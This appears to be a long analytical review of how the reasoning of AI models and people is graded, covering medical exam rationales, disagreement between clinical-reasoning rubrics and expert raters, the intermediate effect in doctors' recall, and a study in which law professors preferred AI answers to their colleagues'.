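*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) examines the seven wrong answers that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gave to 100 licensing-exam questions. In one, R1 wrote that the enzyme hexokinase has a high maximum rate, when it has a low one. A reader who remembers the biochemistry can spot that error without seeing the question. In another, about a patient with a blocked artery in the leg, R1 recognized the emergency, identified an irregular heartbeat as the likely source of the clot and recommended surgery to remove it. But the question asked for the next step, which was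 to start heparin, a drug that prevents further clotting. Someone who read only R1's reasoning would find little to object to.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

The 18% of right answers with flawed rationales are the opposite mismatch. Graders of mathematics also see this mismatch when a right answer comes with an invalid proof. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such cases among 207 multiple-choice quiz questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a medical image. The researchers asked a version of GPT-4 that accepts images to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, in three separate sections. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then judged each section of GPT-4's response while able to see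 the official answer and explanation.

GPT-4 chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4's right answers, or about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one section of the rationale. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4 correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

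This figure is about twice the 18% that Savage and colleagues found because the model also had to interpret images, which it could get wrong, and the physicians had an official explanation to check its reasoning against. Jin and colleagues also defined flaws more broadly. Reasoning had to be "logical, well-organized" to count as fully correct, and an explanation that skipped steps was only partially correct. They defined incorrect reasoning as reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion, so a physician who followed the guidelines closely could rate the reasoning behind a right answer no lower than "partially correct". Some of the 12.4% may therefore be gaps or poor organization rather than errors.

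Whether a flaw is found also depends on the physician judging the rationale. Additional physicians judged the 34 internal medicine cases, and kappa between raters was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. There were only nine physicians in this comparison, and each had different questions, which could explain part of the correlation. The physicians had the official explanations when they judged GPT-4's work. If the weaker ones still missed flaws, "no flaw found" may reflect the physician's knowledge as much as the quality of the rationale.

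A model that misdescribes an image may still get the diagnosis right by working out the answer from the text of the question. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested this with two open models on 171 questions with images from the Spanish exam for specialist training. Accuracy stayed the same when they removed the image or swapped it for one from a different question. These models are smaller than GPT-4, and the journal's quiz may depend more on its images, but reliance on the text could still explain some of the correct answers that came with flawed descriptions.

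The Spanish study also examined reasons directly. The researchers asked four open models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in past exams, and an AI judge compared these reasons with physicians' published comments on why particular options were wrong. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of right answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. The judge could accept a reason that differed from the physician's if it was clinically correct and sufficient, but a reason that was merely too vague counted as wrong. The models' confidence in their answers did not predict unsound reasons.

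*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic result, but it deserves less weight. The best model identified rheumatoid arthritis about 95% of the time, yet specialists judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. The specialists reviewed explanations for only ten patients. In each of four set-ups, GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of them correctly, and the specialists rated two to four of its ten explanations correct. For the two simplest set-ups, the only prompt in the paper is an instruction to state the diagnosis and write nothing else, so it is unclear how the researchers obtained explanations. "Correct" meant that the reasoning aligned with that of human experts, so a sound argument that a rheumatologist would not have used could be rated incorrect.

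### What physicians find in newer models

Singh and Chandrasekhar (*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 2026) come closest to repeating the comparison between right and wrong answers with a newer model. They asked GPT-5 to answer 203 questions from an exam for American orthopaedic trainees, with a brief reason and one supporting reference for each answer. GPT-5 got 78.3% right, almost the same as GPT-4's accuracy on the licensing questions. One reviewer then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 randomly chosen right ones, without knowing which were which. The reference did not exist, or did not support the claim, for 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones.

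The calculation from the previous study gives similar results here. An answer with a good reference is wrong about 14% of the time and an answer with a bad one about 47% of the time, compared with 11% and 50% for GPT-4's rationales. Looking up a citation takes less medical judgment than searching an argument for false logic, but on these figures it is almost as informative. Caution is warranted because only one person did the checking, and the paper's breakdown by source type adds up to 19 bad references, not the 29 in its main result.

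The same reviewer compared GPT-5's reasoning with the exam board's official explanations and gave full marks to 42 of the 44 right answers. This suggests that right answers with wrong reasons had become less common than in the GPT-4 studies, at least on exam questions and by this standard. But it is little help in judging whether good reasoning predicts a right answer, because the reviewer did not score the reasoning behind wrong answers. Concluding that 95% of well-reasoned answers are right would repeat the mistake in the disease-test puzzle, where people hear that 5% of healthy people test positive and assume that 5% of positive results come from healthy people. Singh and Chandrasekhar similarly argue that knowing the reasoning is good when the answer is right is of little use to a reader who can't check the answer.

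Diyasena and colleagues looked only at wrong answers. GPT-5.2 answered 193 questions three times in each of two modes, a fast one and one that reasons for longer, and made 46 errors in 1,158 attempts. Two reviewers compared the explanation for each wrong answer with the official one and identified where it first went wrong. In the fast mode, a common fault was to contradict or misread the question, which a reader can't detect without seeing the question. The reviewers knew that every answer was wrong, so we can't tell how many of these faults they would have noticed otherwise. We also don't know how often the explanations for the 1,112 right answers were faulty. So neither study gives current figures to replace the 65% and 18%.

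### Grading the stages instead of the prose

Another way to examine reasoning is to ask a separate question about each stage and check each answer. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models this way on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models gave a differential diagnosis, then the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, and answered some other questions along the way. Medical students compared the responses with the manual's answer key but did not rate any rationales, so a polished explanation could not raise a model's score.

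Models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. This failure rate exaggerates their weakness because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 0.85^10 = 20% of the time, so it fails 80% of such questions. In the researchers' analysis of accuracy, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential-diagnosis questions than on final-diagnosis questions, a large gap but less alarming than the failure rate.

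Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because a list that is too long also counts as a failure. Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and the models' optional reasoning settings, so the results probably understate what the newest of these models could do. But Braitsch and colleagues found the same weakness in their blood-cancer cases with a scoring method that gave partial credit. All 32 models they tested did worst on alternative diagnoses, averaging 44%, compared with 67% for the main diagnosis.

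The study by Rao and colleagues also introduces a combined score meant to reward balanced performance. It plots a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question as a five-cornered shape and divides the area by that of a perfect shape. If the accuracies are *a* to *e*, in order around the shape, this works out as:

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

A model with the same accuracy on all five scores the square of that accuracy, so 0.90 becomes 0.81 and 0.81 becomes 0.66. The researchers say their score separates models better than overall accuracy does, since it ranges from 0.64 to 0.78 while accuracy ranges from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring alone would produce a range about that wide. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each stage are more informative than the combined score.

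### Checking for errors and judging general quality

None of these studies had the same physicians both search for errors and rate general quality, so there is no direct comparison. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes close to one with an AI judge. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult questions and scored the rationales of 12 models, whose average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The AI judge then scored the same rationales with and without the experts' steps as a reference.

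Without the steps, the judge scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order). With the steps, its scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 and the correlation rose to 0.88. Some of that improvement is built in, since the steps reflect the experts' own view of a good rationale. A model that reached the answer by a different valid route could lose points from both the judge and the experts. Still, when the judge had only a general standard for good reasoning, it gave nearly everything a high score, much as the R-IDEA raters gave o1-preview a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers.

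If a model is wrong 22% of the time and almost all of its rationales get top marks, an answer with top marks is still wrong about 22% of the time. Checking for false logic was more informative, since GPT-4's answers were wrong 50% of the time when the rationale contained false logic and 11% of the time when it didn't. This difference is the main advantage of checking for errors, and it can exist even if the rationale doesn't show how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that knows little about a disease may both misstate the facts and get the diagnosis wrong, even if neither causes the other.

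The advantage shrinks when the main problem is what the model left out. In the blood-cancer study, an AI judge flagged errors in only 8.8% of the reasoning traces, although about half of the models' diagnoses were not fully correct. Braitsch and colleagues did not count incomplete investigations or missed findings as errors, because they measured those separately. The judge also assessed each trace by the information the model had at the time.

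Researchers also disagree about whether busy doctors would benefit from reading rationales. Savage and colleagues propose that clinicians use them to decide whether to trust an answer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the model's confidence in its reasoning traces was not associated with diagnostic accuracy, and the researchers doubt that giving doctors the traces would improve their diagnoses. Neither study tested whether doctors make better decisions with the model's reasoning than without it. The 2026 study withheld the traces from the clinic's doctors, mainly because the traces were too long to read before seeing a patient.

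## Medicine: clinical reasoning scores that disagree with one another

If clinical reasoning is a single ability, different scoring methods should identify broadly the same people as good reasoners, and so should two experts using the same method. R-IDEA raters agreed closely about what a note contained, but agreement is less common when specialists judge the reasoning itself or when researchers score the same people with several instruments.

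### Four kidney specialists

Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, asked four nephrologists to score four AI models from 2025 on nine published cases. Each case had nine steps, from summarizing the patient's problem to planning treatment and what to do if it failed. The nephrologists scored each step 0 (incorrect), 1 (reasonable but suboptimal) or 2 (correct), without knowing which model had written it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 7.57, followed by OpenAI's o3 (7.39), DeepSeek-R1 (7.13) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (6.23). These averages appear to be out of 8, with the four nephrologists' scores for each step added together.

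To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores from more than two raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the raters. For the average of *k* raters, it works out as:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters / k)

V_answers is the variance between answers. V_raters is the variance the raters add, because some are stricter than others and because they disagree about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means all the variation comes from the answers, and 0 means none of it does.

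The ICC for the average of the four nephrologists' marks was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.46. Solving the formula with *k* = 4 shows that the raters added about seven times as much variance as the answers did, so the ICC for a single nephrologist's mark is about 0.12. The average would need marks from nearly 30 nephrologists to reach an ICC of 0.8.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on how much the answers vary. If the maximum is 8, the averages imply that at least 77% of marks were 2s. With so many answers at the top of the scale, even careful raters would have had a low ICC.

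The models' ranking is more trustworthy than the scores for individual answers. Each model's average combines 81 answers, all scored by the same four nephrologists, so much of their disagreement cancels out. Llama's last place is probably real. However, averaging can't remove a preference all four share, such as one for answers laid out as they would do it.

### What the physiotherapists meant by intuition

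*Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026) found even less agreement. Five physiotherapy lecturers in Austria rated what Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about five cases of low back pain. For each case, the models chose diagnostic tests, gave a working diagnosis and then planned treatment. The main score was for "conceptual reasoning", from 0 to 10, where 6 to 8 means competent and 9 or 10 means proficient. Every model had a median of 8 or 9 on every task.

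Yet the ICC for conceptual reasoning was 0.00, so one lecturer's score for an answer did not help predict another's. The ICC was 0.24 for correctness and 0.12 overall. One of the five lecturers left every conceptual reasoning score blank, although that category had the most detailed instructions.

Again, the answers may have been about equally good, but the written comments suggest that the lecturers also disagreed. Some praised DeepSeek-R1 for ordering tests sensibly and some criticized it for ordering them randomly, though not necessarily in the same case. The ratings are also weak evidence for the study's finding that the three models reasoned equally well, because modest differences would not show up in scores this noisy. Knauer and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point difference would take about 23 raters.

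The "intuition" in the title is one of four themes into which the researchers sorted the lecturers' comments, not an item the lecturers rated. The comments answered three open questions about what was helpful, where the reasoning was weak, and how its steps differed from the lecturers' own. Intuition here means the quick pattern recognition or "gut feeling" that comes with experience, and it was the theme on which the models' reasoning differed most from the lecturers'.

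Lecturers who answer a question about how the steps differ from their own are judging resemblance to an expert. The study does not link the answers to patient outcomes. The cases came from published reports, no patient followed a model's plan, and nobody rated a physiotherapist's reasoning for comparison. The comments also show that lecturers knew they were reading AI output, so some may have expected it to lack a gut feeling. The prompt told the models to summarize their reasoning step by step, which left little room for intuition to show.

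Some of the comments are still testable claims. Lecturers thought the models gave too much weight to signs of trouble in the sacroiliac joint, where the spine meets the pelvis, and said they would cut the long lists of treatments to three or four per phase. A trial could show whether patients do better on the shorter plan. Without one, we can't tell whether the lecturers had noticed a fault or only an unfamiliar style. One of them called the reasoning "systematic, comprehensive" and close to the guidelines, but more like a checklist.

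Specialists don't always disagree this much. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studied low back pain, using the records of 160 real patients. Three senior surgeons rated the models' rationales on five scales. Each point on a scale had a description, and the scales most open to interpretation also had worked examples. The surgeons' agreement (ICC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

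For both models, agreement was highest on "trust and satisfaction". It was lower on groundedness, which is whether the case supports the rationale, partly because groundedness scores averaged 4.9 out of 5 and so hardly varied. But the surgeons' trust did not match the models' accuracy. ChatGPT 5.1 diagnosed 87.5% of the musculoskeletal cases correctly and DeepSeek V3.2 diagnosed 76.7%, yet ChatGPT's average trust score was 3.88 and DeepSeek's was 3.96.

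### Four measures of the same students

If raters can agree once they share a scale, the next thing to check is whether different scales give the same result. Covin, Longo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, tried this on about 230 American medical students who had just finished their pre-clinical courses. The researchers scored the students' written work with three instruments:

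- The task checklist gives a point each time a student performs one of 24 reasoning tasks, such as considering an alternative diagnosis. Repeats count.
- The summary rubric covers only the summary statement. It rewards accuracy, a suitably narrowed diagnosis and the use of medical terms, much as R-IDEA does.
- The note rubric scores the recorded history and examination, the differential diagnosis and the planned tests.

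They compared these with a 72-item multiple-choice test. Each item asks how likely a diagnosis is, given a complaint and one piece of clinical data, so there is no prose to score.

| Instruments compared | Students | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice test and task checklist | 229 | 0.17 |
| Multiple-choice test and summary rubric | 227 | 0.11 |
| Task checklist and summary rubric | up to 227 | 0.16 |
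| Multiple-choice test and note rubric | 16 | 0.38 |
| Summary rubric and note rubric | 16 | 0.15 |
| Task checklist and note rubric | 16 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.17 means that one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Careless scoring can't explain such a weak correlation, because raters using the same instrument agreed well, with ICCs from 0.77 to 0.98. The choice of case might explain some of it, since the multiple-choice test covered 26 symptoms, while most students wrote about a single patient, whose disease they might happen to know. But the task checklist and the summary rubric correlated at only 0.16, even though both were applied to work on the same case.

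The one high correlation comes from 16 students, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.89. If it is real, a simple explanation is that both instruments give higher scores to students who write more down. A student who mentions five alternative diagnoses earns five points on the task checklist, and the note rubric also gives credit for documentation.

Covin and colleagues conclude that the instruments measure different components of clinical reasoning. That seems right, but the study can't show which component matters most for patients, because it did not follow the students into practice.

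AI models' results also depend on how reasoning is measured. The multiple-choice test is modelled on the script concordance test, in which test-takers judge how a new piece of information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, and their answers are scored against those of an expert panel. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports four models' results on 750 such questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose R-IDEA scores were almost all perfect, got 58.5%, below the older GPT-4o's 63.6%. Neither matched senior residents or attending physicians.

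o1-preview was far better than attending physicians by one measure of clinical reasoning and worse by another. Newer models may well score higher on both. The script concordance test is also not a neutral standard, because it measures resemblance to expert judgment.

### When experts score below trainees

A measure of expertise should at least give experts higher scores than beginners. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that one common kind of checklist did not. An OSCE is an exam in which candidates see a series of patients, usually played by actors, while an examiner scores them. In the study, 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians each did two 15-minute interviews. Examiners marked what each candidate asked or did on a yes-or-no checklist, and also rated how the candidate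 handled the interview overall.

The experienced physicians scored significantly higher than the students and residents on the overall ratings, but significantly lower on the checklists. An experienced physician who skips questions that won't change the diagnosis loses a checklist point for each one.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed the patients, so diagnostic accuracy doesn't show that the overall ratings were right and the checklists wrong. The examiners may have recognized skill that diagnosis didn't capture, or they may have recognized the manner of an experienced doctor. Other researchers later compared the two methods over 27 exam stations and found only one where the overall ratings rose with training and the checklist scores didn't. Those candidates were all residents, though, and Hodges and colleagues had found the drop in checklist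 scores among doctors who had finished training.

Psychologists had already found a similar pattern, called the intermediate effect, in what doctors write. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, recruited 120 people in Maastricht, 24 at each of five levels: first-year students of allied health sciences (who stood in for laypeople), medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists. Everyone read a 270-word description of a young man with acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, for 30 seconds, 75 seconds or three and a half minutes. Then, with no time limit, they wrote down what they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained the underlying disease process.

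The internists diagnosed the case best, but among participants who had three and a half minutes to read it, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more of the case than the internists. The students' explanations were also longer. Schmidt and Boshuizen counted propositions, which are minimal statements such as "the murmur is diastolic". Of the explanations they print, one by a fourth-year student has 42 propositions and one by an internist with 11 years' experience has 10.

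They think this happens because experienced doctors summarize many details with one concept. An internist who writes "septic condition" has covered 26 of the 71 propositions in the case description. When recalling the case, internists used about five times as many of these summarizing phrases as sixth-year students did. With only 30 seconds to read, the students didn't have time to work through the details, and their advantage in recall disappeared.

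The researchers also drew up a minimal explanation of the case, containing 11 key propositions. The internists wrote less than the students but generally covered more of these propositions. A grader who counted every statement would therefore rank the students first, reversing the ranking based on key propositions.

The effect on recall does not always appear. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1998), two of the original researchers and a colleague repeated most of the study with four cases and found that recall rose steadily with expertise. They could not explain why the experts wrote more this time. De Bruin, van de Wiel and colleagues (2005) did find the effect, under three sets of conditions, and so did Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than experts but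 diagnosed less accurately. Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) found that asking people to elaborate increased experts' recall but did not affect students' recall. So experts can evidently give the details when asked, but often leave them out otherwise.

### What completeness is evidence of

These studies suggest that a full explanation can be a sign of a good advanced student. A language model that accounts for every symptom and justifies six diagnoses is doing what the fourth-year student did, in almost no time. If a rubric rewards that, the model may outscore experts because they no longer explain their reasoning so fully.

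It is unclear how far this explains the models' lead over doctors. Recalling a case is a different task from writing an assessment of one. On R-IDEA, attending physicians scored higher than residents, so experience did not lower scores on that rubric. The instructions also asked for a justification, and the experiment by Wimmers and colleagues suggests that experts respond to such requests. Still, when a model gets ten points and an attending physician gets eight, the difference may reflect thoughts that the doctor had but didn't write down. Researchers could test this by asking the doctors to add what they left out and scoring the notes again. If the doctors then caught up, the original difference was in documentation.

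A good reply to this is that explicit reasoning is worth having even if experts do without it. Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*, reviewed 38 studies of how health students learn to put clinical findings into professional language. They argue that doing this well makes handovers more consistent and efficient, and therefore safer. It also lets a teacher see how a student is thinking. They add that some students' written notes contain too little to judge, and that asking students to think aloud reveals more.

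In the Maastricht study, the internist's ten propositions included an infected aortic valve but not how the bacteria got there, so anyone who doubted the diagnosis would have to ask. The fourth-year student wrote that the patient probably injected drugs, but then blamed the infection on bacteria from a cat bite. The researchers gave credit for contaminated needles in their scoring key. The student's explanation is longer and less expert, but a teacher could quickly find the mistake because the student said where the bacteria came from.

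## Law: professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers

In the medical studies, researchers could often compare an answer with a known diagnosis, but many legal questions have no such standard. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, propose using experts' shared judgment instead, if experts who judge separately tend to favor the same answers. They tried this on contract law, and professors chose an AI's answer over a colleague's about three times in four.

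### Forty questions and 2,918 choices

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from a particular casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Sixteen took part, from 14 US law schools. Each submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers picked 40, ten of each type:

- **Case or code recall** asks what a particular case or statute says.
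- **Doctrine recall** asks for an explanation of a concept, such as the difference between restitution, reliance and expectation damages.
- **Hypotheticals** apply the law to new facts. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke" when the swimmers are halfway there.
- **Policy** asks for the reasons behind a rule, such as why courts disfavor punitive damages in contract cases.

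Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written, spending at most three minutes on each and without doing research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 questions, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model and could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to answer like a contracts professor in office hours, in 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it.

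Finally, in August 2025, each professor judged 150 to 200 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Each pair contained either one human and one AI answer or two AI answers, and the professors chose the one they would rather give a student. The researchers asked them to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but ultimately to go with their "holistic judgment", and expected each choice to take about 45 seconds. Nobody graded the answers as correct or incorrect, but the professors could flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning.

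| | Gemini | NotebookLM | Professors (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-AI comparisons won | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% (2.96–51.15%) |
| Average share of judges who flagged an answer as harmful | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% (1.00–39.75%) |

Together, the two AI systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors and had a harm rate of 3.53%. Every judge preferred the AI overall, choosing it at least 56% of the time. The best professor did about as well as the AI, ranking second behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM when all the comparisons were pooled. An AI judge later ranked newer models above the average professor too.

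The harm flags are the closest the study came to a check for errors, and they suggest that some of the professors' hurried answers had serious problems. But the flags explain little of the AI's lead. Even if every professor's answer flagged as harmful had lost, the AI would still have won roughly 72% of the remaining comparisons. Most of its wins were therefore over answers the judge had not flagged as harmful.

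### The argument from agreement

Sarath Sanga of Yale, one of the paper's authors, explains in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing legal arguments can both be good by the standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. Lawyers can't fully write this standard down, so a rubric would capture only part of it. Experts can apply all of it when they choose between two anonymous answers.

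Salinas and colleagues conclude that the judges were applying a common professional standard, which the AI met, rather than following personal taste. If the judges shared a general liking for AI answers but otherwise followed private preferences, two judges would agree only as often as that liking made them. The researchers calculated this minimum and found that, for every question type, the judges agreed more often than that when choosing between Gemini and a professor.

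They also considered whether AI answers might satisfy average professors but not the best ones. Professors whose own answers won more often were no harder on the AI than the rest. This offers only limited reassurance, because the "best" professors are those whose answers the other judges preferred. If judges like thorough answers, the best professors by this measure are the ones who write thoroughly, and they are unlikely to mark an AI answer down for being thorough.

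Still, it is reasonable to judge legal answers by what experts think of them. A legal argument that nearly every competent lawyer would reject is a bad argument for most practical purposes. Older evidence also suggests that law professors share a standard. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors each marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96. If the question is only which answers professors would want students to read, asking them is the most direct way to find out.

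### A minimum that rewards disagreement

The agreement analysis adds much less support than Salinas and colleagues suggest, because of how they define the minimum. They calculate it separately for each pair of answers. If a share *p* of the judges chose the AI, the minimum is:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2*p*|

When *p* is 75%, the lowest possible rate of agreement is 50%. If two judges each pick the professor's answer a quarter of the time, they agree least often when they never pick it in the same comparison. They then disagree in half the comparisons and agree in the other half.

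If two judges each choose the AI's answer 75% of the time and decide independently, both choose the AI 56.25% of the time and both choose the professor 6.25% of the time, so they agree on 62.5% of choices. The paper gives 50% as the agreement to expect if judges share only a preference for AI, but 50% is the minimum possible agreement, which occurs only if the two judges never choose the professor in the same comparison.

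The measure also has an odd property. The judges made 2,918 choices about 754 different pairs, so about four of them saw each pair on average. Here are the possible results with exactly four judges:

| How the four judges split | Observed agreement | Minimum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

With *K* judges of whom *m* are in the minority, agreement exceeds the minimum by 2*m*(*m* − 1) / (*K*(*K* − 1)). This excess is zero unless at least two judges are in the minority, and it grows as the judges become more divided. If the judges had been unanimous about every pair, sometimes for the AI and sometimes for the professor, their agreement would not have exceeded the minimum, although this would be the best possible evidence of a shared standard. The excess that Salinas and colleagues found therefore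 doesn't show that the judges shared a standard.

It makes more sense to compare the observed agreement with 62.5%. The table does this with kappa. It also shows how many of the ten questions of each type had a clear answer, according to the professors who submitted them.

| Question type | Observed agreement | Kappa, taking chance as 62.5% | Questions with a clear answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
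| Case or code recall | about 0.68 | 0.15 | 9 of 10 |
| Doctrine recall | about 0.65 | 0.07 | 6 of 10 |
| Hypotheticals | about 0.65 | 0.07 | 8 of 10 |
| Policy | about 0.77 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |

For three of the four types, the judges agreed only slightly more often than independent judges would. That small excess could come from differences between the professors, some of whom won about half of their comparisons and others almost none. If their win rates were spread evenly between those extremes, and the judges agreed only on whose answers were generally weaker, the judges would still agree about 64% of the time.

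Policy questions provide the study's best evidence that lawyers share a sense of what makes a good argument. Judges agreed most on these questions, where they had the least to look up. But they might also have agreed because they fall back on a shared taste when neither answer can be plainly wrong. For example, an answer that lists four considerations may look better than one that lists two. With ten questions and no separate measure of quality, the study's results can't show which explanation is right.

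Even perfect agreement among judges would not show that they were rating correctness, since judges who all picked the longer answer would also agree. Law examiners do share such preferences. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

### Right answers that nobody checked

Salinas and colleagues present law as a field where correctness can't be reduced to one solution. Yet the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, or a narrow set of answers that don't conflict. Those 24 include eight of the ten hypotheticals, which the paper calls a paradigmatic example of a task that depends on more than ground truth.

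In one of these hypotheticals, a buyer backs out of a $35,000 contract for a sports car. The dealer pays $500 to list the car at auction and sells it for $30,000. The dealer can usually recover the contract price minus the resale price, plus the cost of reselling, which comes to $5,500. An answer that gives $10,000 is wrong even if its discussion of the considerations is well written.

With an answer key for the 24 questions, the researchers could have counted how often judges preferred a wrong answer to a right one. That would have shown whether professors' preferences track correctness at least where correctness is well defined. They plan to release the data when the paper is published, so someone could still do this. Without such a check, the study doesn't support Nyarko's suggestion, in Stanford Law School's announcement, that the debate should move on from whether AI can give accurate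 answers. (Julian Nyarko of Stanford led the study.)

The AI's lead was at least as large on recall questions as on questions that call for judgment. Gemini won 77.2% of comparisons on case and code recall and 74.2% on hypotheticals, and NotebookLM won 76.8% and 72.7%. The AI's wins are therefore not specific to reasoning, although ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* took the results to imply that AI can handle legal reasoning. This pattern would appear if the AI were better than most professors at everything, or if judges liked its way of writing regardless of the question.

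The AI's answers may well have been more accurate too. The professors were working from memory under time pressure, and the harm flags are also consistent with the AI being more accurate. Only 14 of the professors' 153 answers concerned a subject they didn't teach or had to look up, and excluding those answers hardly changed the results, so unfamiliar topics were not the main reason for the AI's advantage.

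NotebookLM's results raise some doubt that accuracy decided many of the choices. It had access to the casebook, which should have helped on questions that the casebook answers. On those questions it won 42% of its comparisons with Gemini, hardly more than its 40% overall. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have been able to answer without the casebook, or that searching a long book may have interfered with NotebookLM's answers. It may also be that judges with 45 seconds to choose rarely noticed or cared which answer was closer to the book.

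The agreement figures fit this last possibility. When a legal question has a clear answer and one of two responses gets it wrong, competent judges should agree to reject that response. Agreement close to chance suggests either that both responses were usually acceptable and judges chose between them for reasons other than correctness, or that judges often missed the errors.

### Testing for style

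Salinas and colleagues tested whether writing style could explain the AI's lead. They used software to measure seven features of each answer: length, structure, nuance, references to legal authority, confidence, readability, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the judges' choices from the differences in these features between the two answers.

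Length was the only feature that predicted winning. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, measured on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Readability and teaching devices predicted losing, and the other four features made no significant difference.

Other things being equal, judges tended to choose answers with longer words or longer sentences, the only features that the Flesch readability score measures. This contradicts the simplest stylistic explanation for the AI's win, that its answers were easier to read. The judges may have valued precise legal terms that a student needs, or they may have preferred text that sounds like a legal expert.

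The AI won more often than the seven features predicted, especially in the comparisons where they gave it the lowest chance. Salinas and colleagues infer that at least part of its lead comes from content. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on ruling out other explanations, and the software measured only those seven features. It didn't measure whether an answer put the rule before the exception, as a textbook would, or hedged where a professor would. Such habits make an answer resemble expert writing whether or not the law in it is right, so the part of the lead that the features don't explain may reflect these habits as well as content.

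The test could also be wrong in the other direction. An answer may be longer because it mentions an exception that the student needs to know, and the statistical model then attributes the effect of that content to length. Nyarko leans toward this view. In *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School interview, he describes the AI's answers as more complete. He says they went into edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors often went straight to the point.

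The researchers had asked the professors to go straight to the point. A short answer doesn't show that its author knew less, just as recalling less of a case didn't show that experienced doctors knew less than medical students. The limits on the length of the AI's answers did not fully correct for the professors' brevity. The researchers set the range at 50 to 108 words, based on the middle half of the answers that professors had written to their own questions. A quarter of those answers must have been shorter than 50 words, but the models were instructed not to write fewer than 50.

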